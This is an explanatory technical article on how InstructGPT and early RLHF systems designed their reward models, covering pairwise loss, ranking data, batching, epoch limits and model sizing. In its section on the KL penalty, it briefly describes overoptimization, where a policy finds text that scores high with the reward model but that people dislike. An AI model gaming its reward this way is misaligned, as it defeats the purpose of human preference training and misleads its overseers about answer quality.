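# Reward model design choices in InstructGPT and early assistant RLHF

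## What a reward model does in training an assistant

A reward model is a neural network that takes a prompt and an answer and returns one number, a prediction of how much people would prefer that answer. In 2022, OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepMind used reward models to turn language models into assistants through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes OpenAI's result, InstructGPT. OpenAI later trained ChatGPT with the same methods, apart from slight differences in data collection. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) treats the InstructGPT recipe as the canonical one.

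A plain language model predicts the next token (a word or a piece of a word) in a text, which makes it a poor assistant. Lambert gives the base version of Llama 3.1 405B the opening "The president of the united states in 2006 was". The model continues with George W. Bush, then moves on to an executive order, an internet gambling law and a treaty on plant varieties before stating that 2009 began on a Thursday. A model with further training on human preferences names Bush, gives the dates of both terms and stops. Both models contained the knowledge, but the further training changed which of the many possible continuations the model tends to produce.

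### Three stages and their data

OpenAI started from GPT-3, a language model it had trained on internet text, and hired about 40 contractors through Upwork and Scale AI after a screening test. These labelers first wrote demonstrations, which are example answers to prompts. OpenAI then trained GPT-3 to imitate the demonstrations to produce the supervised fine-tuned (SFT) model. The labelers also wrote 11,295 of the 12,725 prompts in the training set, because few customers were yet sending GPT-3 instruction-like prompts.

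Next, labelers ranked four to nine answers from best to worst for each of 33,207 prompts, most of which came from customers trying out early InstructGPT models. This produced about ten times as many ranked pairs as prompts. OpenAI trained the reward model on these rankings.

The last stage, reinforcement learning, used 31,144 customer prompts and no human labels. The language model being trained, called the policy, wrote an answer, and the reward model scored it. The proximal policy optimization (PPO) algorithm then adjusted the policy to make high-scoring answers more likely. Ouyang and colleagues ran this loop for 256,000 answers, roughly eight per prompt.

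A reward model was needed because forty people could not have graded 256,000 answers during the training run. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) had made the same point about video games and simulated robots, where a learner may need thousands of hours of experience. They estimated that learning a separate model of the reward reduced the human effort by a factor of about 1,000. For one Atari game, the labels cost about $36 at the US minimum wage and the computing about $25. The drawback is that the policy trains against a prediction of human judgment, including the prediction's errors.

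Labelers preferred the 175-billion-parameter InstructGPT's answers to those of GPT-3 85% of the time, and they preferred even the 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT's answers to those of the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3. They also preferred InstructGPT's answers 73% of the time to those of the SFT model, which was fine-tuned only on demonstrations. The comparisons and reinforcement learning therefore improved the answers considerably beyond what imitation alone had achieved.

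### From predicting tokens to returning a score

GPT-3 is a transformer, a type of network that computes a list of numbers, called the hidden state, at every position in a text. Normally, a final layer, the unembedding layer, converts the hidden state into one score for each token in the vocabulary, and these scores become the probabilities of the next token. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler, Stiennon et al., 2019) used a version of GPT-2 for early experiments of this kind. Its hidden state had 1,280 numbers and its vocabulary had 50,257 tokens, so the unembedding layer needed about 64 million weights.

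To make a reward model, one takes that layer off and puts a much smaller one in its place, the reward head:

r = w·h + b

Here h is the hidden state at the end of the answer, w is a list of weights of the same length, w·h is the sum of the products of their matching entries, and b is a constant. For the GPT-2 model above, w and b together contain 1,281 numbers. The reward model keeps all the layers below the head, and so keeps whatever the network has learned about language. Training then adjusts the head and those layers together.

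The new head starts with random weights. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) found that these starting weights and the order of the data both affected the result. They trained reward models with three to ten random seeds and kept the one that did best on held-out comparisons.

The score is read at the end because this kind of transformer processes text from left to right, so the hidden state at each position reflects only the text up to that point, and only the last one covers the whole answer. *The N+ Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO* (Huang, Noukhovitch and colleagues, 2024), an open reproduction of OpenAI's summarization pipeline, shows the head's output at every token of one short answer. The output was −4.87 at the first token, 0.24 at the closing question mark and 0.65 at the end-of-text token, and only the 0.65 is used as the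 score. Outputs at earlier tokens were almost always negative for every policy and reward model examined. They shouldn't be treated as running grades of an unfinished answer, since training applies the loss only to the score at the end.

### Learning a score from comparisons

Labelers could have graded each answer and the reward model could have learned to predict the grades, but Ziegler and colleagues found in early experiments that people had trouble making consistent fine distinctions when asked for an absolute number, and that comparisons were almost as useful. A comparison only records which answer the labeler preferred, so the method needs an assumption that links preferences to numerical scores.

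That assumption is the Bradley–Terry model. It gives each item a positive strength p and sets the probability that a judge prefers A to B at p_A / (p_A + p_B). Writing each strength as e^r, so that the score r can be any number, and dividing through gives

P(A preferred to B) = σ(r_A − r_B), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

The logistic function σ turns any number into a probability. Christiano and colleagues compare it to Elo ratings in chess, where the gap between two players' ratings gives the odds of the game.

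Training makes the judgments that labelers actually gave as probable as possible under this formula. For each pair, with r_w the score of the answer the labeler preferred and r_l the score of the other, the loss is

loss = −log σ(r_w − r_l).

Suppose the reward model gives answer A a score of 1.5 and answer B a score of 0.5. The gap is 1, and σ(1) is 0.73, so the model predicts a 73% probability that a labeler will choose A. If the labeler chooses A, the loss is 0.31 and the gradient on each score has a magnitude of 0.27. If the labeler chooses B, the loss is 1.31 and the magnitude is 0.73, nearly three times as large. The table compares this gap with a smaller and a larger one, for a pair on which 73% of labelers would choose A.

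| Score gap, A minus B | Predicted chance of A | Loss if labeler picks A | Loss if labeler picks B | Average loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| 1 | 73% | 0.31 | 1.31 | 0.58 |
| 3 | 95% | 0.05 | 3.05 | 0.86 |

The average loss is lowest when the predicted probability matches the real split of opinion among labelers. Widening the score gap to 3 in favor of answer A would lower the loss for each labeler who picks A, but raise it by far more for each labeler who doesn't. The gap between two scores can therefore be read as the logarithm of the odds that a labeler prefers one answer to the other.

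The 73% figure is realistic. InstructGPT's labelers agreed with one another 72.6% of the time. In a separate test, Ouyang and colleagues trained reward models on data from four fifths of the labelers. The models predicted those labelers' choices with 72.4% accuracy and the remaining fifth's with 69.6%. A reward model this accurate predicts a labeler's choice about as well as another labeler would, which is useful, but it still mispredicts more than a quarter of the choices.

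Under the Bradley–Terry assumption, the chance that a labeler picks the lower-scoring answer approaches zero as the gap in reward grows, but a tired labeler may click the wrong button however large the gap is. Christiano and colleagues allowed for this by assuming that 10% of responses were random. The InstructGPT loss has no such term.

The loss depends only on the difference between two answers' scores. Adding 100 to every score leaves each gap unchanged, so the predicted probabilities and the loss also stay the same. The constant b in the formula for the head cancels out of the difference between two scores, so comparisons cannot determine its value. Because each comparison is between two answers to the same prompt, a reward model could also add 5 to the score of every answer to a cooking prompt and nothing to answers about law without changing the loss. A lone score of 0.65 is therefore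 little evidence of whether an answer is good. The loss does depend on the scale of the scores. Doubling them all turns a gap of 1 into a gap of 2, which raises the predicted probability from 73% to 88%.

### Four networks in the reinforcement learning stage

Once the reward model is trained, the policy starts as a copy of a supervised model and writes answers for the reward model to score. PPO uses each score to raise or lower the probability of the tokens in that answer. The raw score is a poor guide to whether the probability should rise or fall. If most answers to an easy prompt score about 1.5, then 0.73 is a bad score, and PPO should make that answer less likely even though its score is positive.

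PPO needs an estimate of the reward to expect, and the value function supplies it. The value function is another network with a head that returns one number, but PPO uses its output at every token, as a prediction of the answer's final reward. In Lambert's example, the value function predicts 0.45 near the start of an answer, and the finished answer scores 0.73. The difference of 0.28, called the advantage, is positive, so PPO makes the tokens more likely. In InstructGPT, as in the earlier summarization work, the value function began as a copy of the reward model.

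PPO also limits the size of each step. It divides a token's probability under the updated policy by its probability under the policy that wrote the answer. Once that ratio is outside a narrow band around 1, moving it further away no longer improves the training objective, as *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (2017) explains. InstructGPT used a band from 0.8 to 1.2.

These small steps can still add up to a long journey, and a reward model is reliable only on answers like those it has seen. Far from them, a policy can find text that scores high and that people dislike, a failure known as overoptimization. The KL penalty works against this. It compares the policy with a reference model, a frozen copy of the policy as it was before reinforcement learning, and deducts from the reward:

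R = r − β log( π(answer) / π_ref(answer) )

where π and π_ref are the probabilities that the policy and the reference model give the answer, and β sets how much the deduction weighs. Stiennon and colleagues gave two purposes for it. It keeps the policy from collapsing onto a single way of answering, and it keeps the answers close to those the reward model saw in training. In their final run with a 1.3-billion-parameter policy, β was 0.05 and the logarithm averaged 18 by the end, so the deduction came to about 0.9. Moving that far from the reference model paid off only if it raised the score by at least as much, which on the Bradley–Terry scale is the gap for a 71% preference.

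InstructGPT used a lighter penalty, with a β of 0.02. Reinforcement learning still made the models worse at some standard reading-comprehension tests, and raising β a hundredfold lowered the reward without fixing this. Ouyang and colleagues fixed most of the decline by mixing ordinary next-token training on GPT-3's original data into the PPO updates.

This stage therefore involves four networks, and PPO changes two of them.

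| Network | What it returns | Does PPO change it? |
|---|---|---|
| Policy | Probabilities for the next token, and so the answers | Yes |
| Reference model | Probabilities for the same tokens before reinforcement learning | No |
| Reward model | One score for a finished answer | No |
| Value function | A prediction, at every token, of the reward to come | Yes |

The reward model can itself be a large language model, so its size directly affects the cost of a training run.

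### Where the recipe came from and what it left open

OpenAI built InstructGPT from methods it had been testing for five years. Christiano and colleagues, at OpenAI and DeepMind, asked people to compare video clips one or two seconds long and trained small reward networks from scratch. The network for Atari games had four convolutional layers, a layer of 64 units and a single output. In 2019 Ziegler and colleagues applied the idea to text, adding a randomly initialized linear head to a pretrained GPT-2. Their summarizers mostly copied whole sentences from the source, possibly because labelers used copying as a quick check for accuracy. A year later Stiennon and colleagues kept in closer touch with their labelers, started the reward model from a supervised summarizer and used the pairwise loss given above. People preferred their models' summaries to the human-written ones in the dataset. InstructGPT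 extended this pipeline from summarization to the varied prompts that customers submitted.

The basic method leaves several choices open, and OpenAI had real alternatives for four of them. One was how to train on a ranking of several answers, which can be split into many pairs. OpenAI could shuffle the pairs like any other data, keep them together in a single batch, or replace them with a loss on the whole set of answers, as Ziegler and colleagues had done when their labelers picked the best of four. It kept the pairs together. Another choice was the size of the reward model. Stiennon and colleagues had made theirs as large as the policy, but InstructGPT used a 6-billion-parameter reward model for every policy, including the one with 175 billion parameters.

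OpenAI also had to choose which weights to start the reward model from. The 2019 work had started from the pretrained language model and the 2020 work from a supervised one, and by then OpenAI also had a GPT-3 model fine-tuned on public language datasets. Finally, the pairwise loss does not determine the zero point of the score, so developers have to choose it. Christiano and colleagues had shifted and rescaled the rewards to a mean of zero and a constant spread, and Ziegler and colleagues had done the same using samples from the original language model. For InstructGPT, OpenAI shifted the scores so that the labelers' demonstrations averaged zero.

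## InstructGPT: training on every pair from a ranking of four to nine answers

OpenAI trained InstructGPT's reward model on every pair of answers in a labeler's ranking, with all the pairs from one prompt in the same training step. InstructGPT drew on two earlier OpenAI projects that had collected human judgments in other ways.

### From picking a winner to ordering the whole set

In 2019 Ziegler and colleagues showed labelers four texts for each prompt and asked for the best one. Their reason was the cost of reading. A labeler who has already read a long article can judge four summaries of it for little more effort than two. They trained the reward model with a softmax loss:

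loss = −log( e^(r_b) / (e^(r_1) + e^(r_2) + e^(r_3) + e^(r_4)) )

Here r_b is the score of the text the labeler picked, and the sum in the denominator covers all four texts. The fraction is the predicted probability that the labeler picks that text. With two texts, the fraction reduces to the Bradley–Terry formula.

A best-of-four label does not record the order of the three losing texts. The labels were also noisy. On the sentiment and Reddit summary tasks, the researchers agreed with one another on about 60% of four-way choices, where guessing would give 25%. They agreed with the hired labelers on 38% of the sentiment choices and 46% of the summary choices.

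A year later, Stiennon and colleagues reduced the number of summaries compared at a time to two, switched to the pairwise loss, and collected 64,832 comparisons. Each judgment was now simple to interpret, but a labeler had to read a Reddit post and two summaries to produce a single comparison.

InstructGPT kept the pairwise loss but returned to showing labelers many answers at once, to collect comparisons faster. A ranking of K answers implies K(K−1)/2 comparisons, which is 6 for four answers and 36 for nine. To rank nine answers, a labeler reads the prompt once and each answer once. If the same 36 comparisons were collected as separate pairs, labelers would read the prompt 36 times and read 72 answers, counting repeats.

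Ranking several answers is harder than choosing between two, as the survey *Reward Models in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) points out, but it also yields more information. InstructGPT's labelers first rated each answer from 1 to 7 and answered yes-or-no questions about it, such as whether it gave harmful advice. They then ranked the answers.

OpenAI encouraged labelers to mark answers of similar quality as ties, and dropped the tied pairs before training. A tie between two of nine answers removes only one of the 36 pairs. Bradley–Terry has no outcome for "equally good", so dropping the pair is the easy solution. As a result, no example trained the reward model to give two answers the same score, and the gap between two tied answers' scores depends only on how each compared with the rest.

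### One prompt as one batch element

For one prompt, the InstructGPT loss is

loss = −(1 / (K choose 2)) × Σ log σ(r_w − r_l)

The sum adds the pairwise loss over all pairs in the ranking, and (K choose 2) = K(K−1)/2 is the number of pairs. Training averages this loss over prompts.

Dividing by (K choose 2) gives every prompt equal weight. A prompt with nine answers supplies 36 pairs and a prompt with four supplies 6, so without the division the longer ranking would count six times as much. With it, each pair from the longer ranking is weighted by 1/36 and each pair from the shorter one by 1/6.

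Suppose a labeler ranks four answers A > B > C > D, and the reward model gives them scores of 2, 1, 0.5 and −1. These scores match the labeler's order, but they give the correct preference in each pair a probability below 1.

| Pair | Score gap | Predicted chance of this order | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| A over B | 1 | 73% | 0.3133 |
| A over C | 1.5 | 82% | 0.2014 |
| A over D | 3 | 95% | 0.0486 |
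| B over C | 0.5 | 62% | 0.4741 |
| B over D | 2 | 88% | 0.1269 |
| C over D | 1.5 | 82% | 0.2014 |

The six losses sum to about 1.366, and dividing by six gives 0.228 for the prompt. More than a third of the total comes from B and C, the pair with the smallest gap.

The simplest way to train on such data is to combine the pairs from all prompts into one dataset and shuffle it. Ouyang and colleagues found that a reward model trained this way overfit within a single pass, fitting its training pairs at the expense of its predictions on other data. They attributed this to repetition. Each answer in a ranking of K answers belongs to K−1 pairs, so after shuffling it takes part in K−1 separate updates of the weights, or eight for a ranking of nine. The reward model already tended to overfit when it saw its data a second time, and training on the shuffled pairs meant that it saw the same answers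 repeatedly within the first pass.

One plausible mechanism is memorization. An early update on answers A and B raises the score of A. When A is later paired with C, the network has already trained on the exact text of A, so it can lower its loss by recognizing A as a winner without learning what made it good. Ouyang and colleagues did not test this directly.

To fix this, InstructGPT treats all the pairs from one prompt as a single batch element. The network scores the K answers, computes all the pair losses from those scores, and makes one update, so each answer enters only one update per pass. In the example, answer C's loss to A pulls its score down with a strength of 0.18 (one minus the predicted 82%), its loss to B pulls it down with 0.38, and its win over D pushes it up with 0.18. The first and last cancel, and C moves down by an amount proportional to 0.38. In a shuffled dataset,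 the same three forces act at different times, possibly hundreds of updates apart, and the network changes in between.

Batching also saves computation. Nearly all the computation for the loss is in the forward passes, each of which runs the network once over a prompt and an answer. Computing 36 logistic functions from nine scores takes almost none. Scoring the 36 pairs of a nine-answer ranking separately takes 72 forward passes, two for each pair, while scoring each answer once takes nine. Ouyang and colleagues count one pass per pair, so their comparison is 36 to nine. For a ranking of four answers, batching reduces the number of passes from 12 to four.

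OpenAI put 64 prompts in each batch, so a batch held at most 576 answers and 2,304 comparisons. One pass over the 33,207 prompts takes about 519 updates. For Llama 3, Meta later shared more of the computation by packing several answers to a prompt into one sequence.

### Why 36 pairs are not 36 labels

The pairs in a ranking contain overlapping information. If a labeler ranks A above B and B above C, then A above C follows and adds no new judgment. A single mistake can also affect many pairs. If a labeler ranking nine answers misses a false statement in one and puts that answer first when it should be last, all eight pairs that include it are wrong.

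A label with N possible values carries at most log2 N bits of information. One bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question whose answers are equally likely.

| What the labeler records | Possible results | Most it can carry | Pairs it implies |
|---|---|---|---|
| The better of two answers | 2 | 1 bit | 1 |
| The best of four answers | 4 | 2 bits | 3 |
| The order of four answers | 24 | 4.6 bits | 6 |
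| The order of nine answers | 362,880 | 18.5 bits | 36 |

Nine answers form 36 pairs. Independent comparisons of that many pairs could carry up to 36 bits, but a ranking of nine without ties carries at most log2 9!, or about 18.5 bits. Ranking still uses the labeler's time efficiently, because it yields up to about two bits for each answer read, compared with half a bit for a single pair. The advantage is therefore about fourfold, not the eightfold that counting pairs would suggest.

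All 36 pairs also come from one prompt and one labeler. They compare nine answers to that prompt in detail but provide no direct information about other prompts, so a dataset of rankings is much less varied than its number of pairs suggests.

### What OpenAI measured

Ouyang and colleagues tested the reward model with five-fold cross-validation, holding out each fifth of the labelers in turn and using three random seeds. It predicted the preferences of labelers whose comparisons were in the training data with 72.4 ± 0.4% accuracy, and those of held-out labelers with 69.6 ± 0.9% accuracy.

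The drop of 2.8 points is small, so the reward models had mostly learned preferences that the labelers shared, which is good evidence against overfitting to particular people. The experiment did not examine overfitting to particular answers, the problem that batching addresses, because it did not compare batched with shuffled pairs.

InstructGPT reports that shuffled pairs caused overfitting in one pass and that batching gave "much improved validation accuracy and log loss", but it gives no accuracies, losses or training curves for either version. It also gives none for its findings that several epochs (full passes over the data) quickly overfit the model and that changing the learning rate by up to 50% made little difference. If the final reward model reached about 72% accuracy, "much improved" implies that the shuffled version was well below that, but nobody outside OpenAI can tell by how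 much.

An outsider also can't tell which part of the change helped. The rankings held about ten times as many pairs as prompts. If the shuffled version used 64 pairs per batch and the final one used 64 prompts, the shuffled version made about ten times as many updates in a single pass. Those extra updates could cause overfitting, and so could training on the same answers repeatedly. A lower learning rate or a larger batch might have reduced the overfitting. The final version clearly saves forward passes, however, even without an experiment to show it, and that saving would justify the design even if the gain in accuracy were modest.

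### Pairs or the likelihood of the whole ranking

Splitting a ranking into pairs is not the only way to learn from it. The Plackett–Luce model gives a probability to the whole order, by treating the ranking as a series of choices. The labeler picks the best answer of all, then the best of those left, and so on, and each pick follows the softmax formula that Ziegler and colleagues used. For the ranking A > B > C > D, the probability is

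P = e^(r_A) / (e^(r_A) + e^(r_B) + e^(r_C) + e^(r_D)) × e^(r_B) / (e^(r_B) + e^(r_C) + e^(r_D)) × e^(r_C) / (e^(r_C) + e^(r_D))

With scores of 2, 1, 0.5 and −1, the three factors are 0.61, 0.57 and 0.82. Their product, P = 0.286, is the probability the model assigns to this exact order, and the loss, −log P, is about 1.252.

The pairwise sum for the same scores was 1.366. Plackett–Luce's lower figure doesn't make it the better loss, because the two losses assign probability to different sets of outcomes. Six separate comparisons have 64 possible combinations of results, and only 24 of them are consistent with a ranking. The other 40 contain a cycle, such as A over B, B over C and C over A. The pairwise loss treats the comparisons as independent, so it assigns some probability to these cycles, while Plackett–Luce assigns all of its probability to the 24 rankings.

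Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2023), in *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons*, worked out what this difference costs. They assume that labelers' rankings really do follow Plackett–Luce, and that the true reward is linear:

r = θ·φ

Here φ is a known vector of features of the prompt and answer, and θ is an unknown vector of weights, both with bounded norm. In a reward model, φ corresponds to the last hidden state and θ to the weights of the reward head, so the theory describes training the head on top of a frozen network.

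Under these assumptions, both methods converge on the true weights as the number of rankings grows. Splitting works because Plackett–Luce implies Bradley–Terry for every pair, so the chance that A ranks above B depends only on their two scores, whatever else is in the set. The loss for each pair is therefore correct on its own, and the method's only mistake is to treat the pairs as independent. The bound on its error shrinks with the square root of the number of rankings, so splitting each ranking of nine answers into 36 pairs doesn't multiply the effective sample size by 36.

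With enough data, the full-ranking likelihood is more efficient than the pairwise one, meaning its estimates vary less around the true weights for the same number of rankings. Zhu and colleagues checked this in a simulation with three random features, rankings of four and nine answers, and 10 to 500 samples. Both methods' errors shrank with more samples. The full-ranking error was smaller, and the gap was larger for nine answers than for four, as expected if splitting rankings into pairs loses more information when the rankings are longer.

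The proof applies in the limit of large samples. For a fixed number of rankings, the paper's guarantee is weaker for the full-ranking method than for splitting, because only the full-ranking guarantee worsens as K grows. Zhu and colleagues attribute this to a loose proof, and their simulation supports that explanation.

This result does not directly apply to a 6-billion-parameter network. InstructGPT trained the layers that produce the features along with the head, as the paper acknowledges, and a theory with fixed features cannot address a network that memorizes answers. The Plackett–Luce model also makes the strong assumption that labelers build the order from the top down and that the odds between two answers don't depend on the others on the screen. InstructGPT's labelers had already rated every answer separately, and they could declare ties, which the basic formula doesn't allow. When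 a ranking is split into pairs, a tie only means dropping one pair. Long rankings may fit the assumption even less well, because people can keep only a limited number of items in mind. Zhu and colleagues cite a recommendation of at most seven options, and InstructGPT used up to nine.

A Plackett–Luce loss would have needed as few forward passes as the pairwise loss, because it also requires just one score per answer. It would also have used each answer in only one update.

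According to Lambert, Starling 7B and 34B, two popular early models trained with RLHF, used a K-wise loss based on Plackett–Luce, and a reward model trained this way works like any other after training. Starling shows that the loss is practical for language models, but testing whether it beats a pairwise loss would require training two reward models on the same rankings, one with each loss.

Without such a test, pairs have remained the usual choice. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark for reward models, calls pairs of chosen and rejected answers the canonical formulation. Some projects still used data with more than two answers. DeepMind's Sparrow used a softmax over several answers, and the OpenAssistant project collected rankings from volunteers. Interest in whole rankings continues in robotics, where *Beyond Pairwise Feedback* (2026) says that splitting a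 ranking into pairs keeps the data but discards the ranking's joint structure.

### The one-epoch rule

OpenAI's explanation of the shuffling problem depends on the claim that a reward model overfits when it sees its data twice. Ziegler and colleagues had already stopped after one epoch because they feared overfitting to a small amount of human data. Ouyang and colleagues did the same, and reported that further epochs led to "obvious deterioration in the validation loss". Many later developers adopted the one-epoch limit as a rule.

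A model can improve even as its validation loss worsens. InstructGPT's SFT models also overfit on validation loss after one epoch, but OpenAI trained them for 16 because the extra epochs improved both their reward model scores and the ratings people gave their answers. To test whether the same is true of reward models, researchers could train one policy against a one-epoch reward model and another against a three-epoch one, then have people compare the answers. Ouyang and colleagues report no such test.

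*Iterative Data Smoothing* (Zhu, Jordan and Jiao, 2024) gives the most detailed explanation of the rule. Its example has three options with true rewards of 1, 0 and 0. The data contain a thousand comparisons of the first option with the second, but only one of the first with the third. The thousand comparisons are enough to estimate the first gap accurately. The single comparison has a 27% chance of favoring the third option, since σ(1) is 0.73. The pairwise loss on that comparison keeps falling as the gap widens in the winner's favor, so training to convergence drives the gap toward infinity. In the 27% of cases where the third option wins, it ends up with the highest score, and a policy trained on these scores would choose it.

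Stopping training early prevents this. If all scores start equal, one training step moves each score in proportion to the option's wins minus its losses. The first option beats the second about 731 times and loses about 269 times, for a net of 462. Its one unlucky loss to the third option reduces that to 461, still far above the third option's net of 1. Comparisons that are rare in the data therefore have little effect on the scores in a short training run and reach their full effect only in a long one.

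The example is suggestive for language data because nearly every answer there is rare, although a network, unlike a table of three scores, shares what it learns between similar texts. Zhu and colleagues also tested networks with 125 million, 1 billion and 3 billion parameters on the prompts and answers in Anthropic's public helpfulness and harmlessness data. They replaced the human labels with labels drawn from a 6-billion-parameter reward model so that they could check results against a known true reward. With the standard loss, the reward models began to overfit after one to two epochs. Because this data consists of single pairs, the repeats came only from extra epochs. The result supports OpenAI's premise that training on an answer again does harm.

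The same paper proposes a way to keep training, which is to mix every label with the model's own prediction after each epoch. In the network experiments the prediction had a weight of 0.7, so a label of 1 on a pair that the model put at 60% would become 0.3 × 1 + 0.7 × 0.6 = 0.72. Where comparisons are plentiful, the scores get close to the true split before the labels change much. Where they are scarce, the prediction stays near one half and the label moves toward it, which reduces the effect of chance in the original label. With these smoothed labels, the validation loss kept falling past the second epoch. Policies trained against the smoothed reward models also kept gaining true reward, while those trained against the standard ones began to lose it within a few thousand steps of PPO.

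The case for more epochs rests mainly on accuracy, the share of comparisons the reward model orders correctly. *A Long Way to Go* (2023), a study of how answer length influences RLHF, trained reward models until accuracy on held-out data stopped rising, which usually took one or two epochs. For a separate analysis, the researchers trained for five epochs, and accuracy still did not fall significantly. Malik and colleagues trained a range of reward models for their benchmark, in which the model must pick the one correct answer out of four, and found that more than one epoch can help, contrary to accepted practice.

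These results are compatible because loss depends on the size of the score gap between two answers, while accuracy depends only on which answer scores higher. If 73% of labelers prefer answer A, a score gap of 3 in A's favor gives a higher average loss than a gap of 1, but the same accuracy. A reward model trained for several epochs may therefore order answers as well as before even as its score gaps become far too large.

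Whether that matters depends on how the reward model is used. Best-of-n sampling, which draws n answers and keeps the one with the highest score, needs only the order. PPO also uses the size of the gaps. If every gap triples and β stays the same, the KL penalty counts for a third as much relative to the reward, and the policy moves further from answers like those the reward model was trained on. Malik and colleagues found that scores on their benchmark strongly correlated with best-of-n results. The scores were a less reliable guide for PPO, where a high-scoring reward model could do badly if it came from a different model family than the policy. A gain in benchmark accuracy from a second epoch is therefore a better sign for best-of-n than for PPO.

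At Nvidia, Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *RLBFF*, trained their Bradley–Terry reward model for only one epoch because, they argued, such models are known to overfit beyond that, citing *Iterative Data Smoothing*. They saved a checkpoint every 50 updates and searched for the best one, which could come before the end of the epoch. They trained their generative reward models, which write out their reasoning before giving a verdict, for three epochs with reinforcement learning. The one-epoch rule concerns the pairwise loss on a scalar score and does not obviously apply to that kind of training.

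In *Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning*, Hollinsworth, Dombrowski and colleagues (2026) trained reward models with a linear head for two epochs, on top of language models with up to 405 billion parameters. They froze the original weights and trained added low-rank matrices. They also smoothed the labels, treating each recorded preference as 95% likely to be right. The loss on a pair is then lowest at a score gap of log(0.95 / 0.05), about 2.9, and rises beyond it. A single comparison can no longer drive the gap toward infinity, which removes the failure in the three-option example. The allowance for random responses in the 2017 Atari work was a similar safeguard. InstructGPT's loss had no such safeguard, but stopping after one epoch partly served the same purpose.

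## InstructGPT: one 6-billion-parameter reward model for policies of every size

OpenAI trained InstructGPT policies with 1.3, 6 and 175 billion parameters, all against the same 6-billion-parameter reward model. The largest policy was about 29 times the size of the reward model. Labs had no settled rule for sizing a reward model relative to its policy. Stiennon and colleagues had kept the policy, reward model and value function the same size, Anthropic trained preference models with up to 52 billion parameters, and DeepMind used reward models with 7 and 70 billion.

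### The reasons OpenAI gave

Ouyang and colleagues tried reward models with 175 billion parameters, which could potentially reach a lower validation loss, meaning better predictions on comparisons outside the training data. OpenAI rejected them because their training was less stable, which made them poor starting points for PPO's value function. Using a 175B reward model and value function would also have greatly increased the computation that PPO needed. In preliminary experiments, 6B reward models trained stably across a wide range of learning rates and produced "equally strong PPO models".

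That explanation contains three claims: a small reward model is more stable to train, takes less compute to use, and is good enough to train a much larger policy. The compute savings can mostly be worked out by arithmetic. Stability depends on the training settings and on how the weights are used afterwards. Testing whether a small reward model is good enough requires training policies against reward models of different sizes and having people compare the answers. OpenAI did some version of this, but Ouyang and colleagues give their reasons without loss curves, learning rates or win rates for the 175B models. Readers therefore can't tell how often the large runs failed, how much lower their loss was, or how much policies described as "equally strong" could still differ.

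Sharing one reward model also made the policies easier to compare. In the summarization work, a 6.7B policy wrote better summaries than a 1.3B one, but it had also trained against a larger reward model, so the larger policy or the larger reward model could have caused the improvement. InstructGPT's three policies shared a reward model and a starting point for the value function. The comparison was still imperfect, because OpenAI trained the value function at a lower learning rate for the 175B policy (5 × 10⁻⁶ instead of 9 × 10⁻⁶).

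The smallest InstructGPT policy had 1.3 billion parameters, so the shared reward model was more than four times its size.

OpenAI also used the reward model's scores outside reinforcement learning. It chose the final SFT models by these scores because it had found that they predicted human preferences better than validation loss did. Two of the researchers also held a contest in which each spent an hour trying to write the best introductory prompt for GPT-3, and the prompt that led to the highest reward model score won. These scores guided choices about 175B models, so OpenAI evidently trusted the 6B reward model to score answers from much larger models.

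### What the smaller networks saved

PPO keeps four networks in memory, and the two it trains take up far more space than the two it only runs. Ouyang and colleagues stored weights as 16-bit numbers, kept 32-bit master copies and trained with the Adam optimizer, which tracks two running averages for every weight. Each trained parameter therefore takes about 16 bytes (2 for the weight, 2 for its gradient, 4 for the master copy and 8 for the averages), while each frozen parameter takes only 2.

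The table applies these figures to several combinations as an illustration. It is not OpenAI's own accounting, and it omits the intermediate results a network stores while it runs.

| Policy and reference | Reward model | Value function | Memory for policy and reference | Memory for reward model | Memory for value function | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 175B | 6B | 6B | 3,150 GB | 12 GB | 96 GB | 3.3 TB |
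| 175B | 175B | 6B | 3,150 GB | 350 GB | 96 GB | 3.6 TB |
| 175B | 175B | 175B | 3,150 GB | 350 GB | 2,800 GB | 6.3 TB |
| 1.3B | 6B | 6B | 23 GB | 12 GB | 96 GB | 131 GB |
| 1.3B | 1.3B | 1.3B | 23 GB | 3 GB | 21 GB | 47 GB |

The weights, gradients and optimizer states for InstructGPT's largest run would fill at least 41 accelerators with 80 GB of memory each. If all four networks in the run had 175 billion parameters, they would fill 79.

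Nearly all of this saving comes from the value function. Using a 175B reward model with a 6B value function would have added only about 0.3 TB. OpenAI could have done this by training a second, 6B reward model and initializing the value function from it, which would also have avoided the unstable starting point. The reasons that Ouyang and colleagues give do not rule out this combination, because they apply more to a 175B value function than to a 175B reward model.

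The shared 6B networks increased the resources needed to train the 1.3B policy. The value function alone would need four times as much memory as the policy and its reference model together.

Using 6B reward and value models also reduces computation. By a common rule of thumb, running a network once takes about 2 operations per parameter for each token, and training it takes about 6. The policy and value function are both run and trained, so they take 8 operations per parameter each, while the reference and reward models are only run and take 2 each. Four 175B networks would need about 3.5 trillion operations per token, and InstructGPT's combination needs about 1.8 trillion.

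The final InstructGPT recipe saved a smaller share of compute than this because it mixed in eight examples of GPT-3's original training data for every answer. Training the policy on those examples takes the same compute whatever the size of the reward model. If the examples were as long as the answers, the smaller networks would have cut total compute by only about 14%. OpenAI's remark about saving compute applies best to PPO without the extra data.

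### Why the value function started from the reward model

PPO computes each token's advantage from the value function's predictions, so random predictions would push the policy in random directions at the start of training, when the policy still has all the abilities it learned from demonstrations. A reward model looks like a natural starting point for the value function because it already contains information about what makes an answer good and returns scores on the right scale.

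In OpenAI's earlier experiments, published in 2019, Ziegler and colleagues used the same transformer for the policy and the value function. Stiennon and colleagues compared this with using two separate networks and found that the separate ones reached a clearly higher reward. Their explanation was that early updates to the value function can partly destroy what the policy learned in pretraining when the two share weights. They measured the reward model's score, not human preferences, so the comparison shows that separation helps optimization but not how much it improves summaries.

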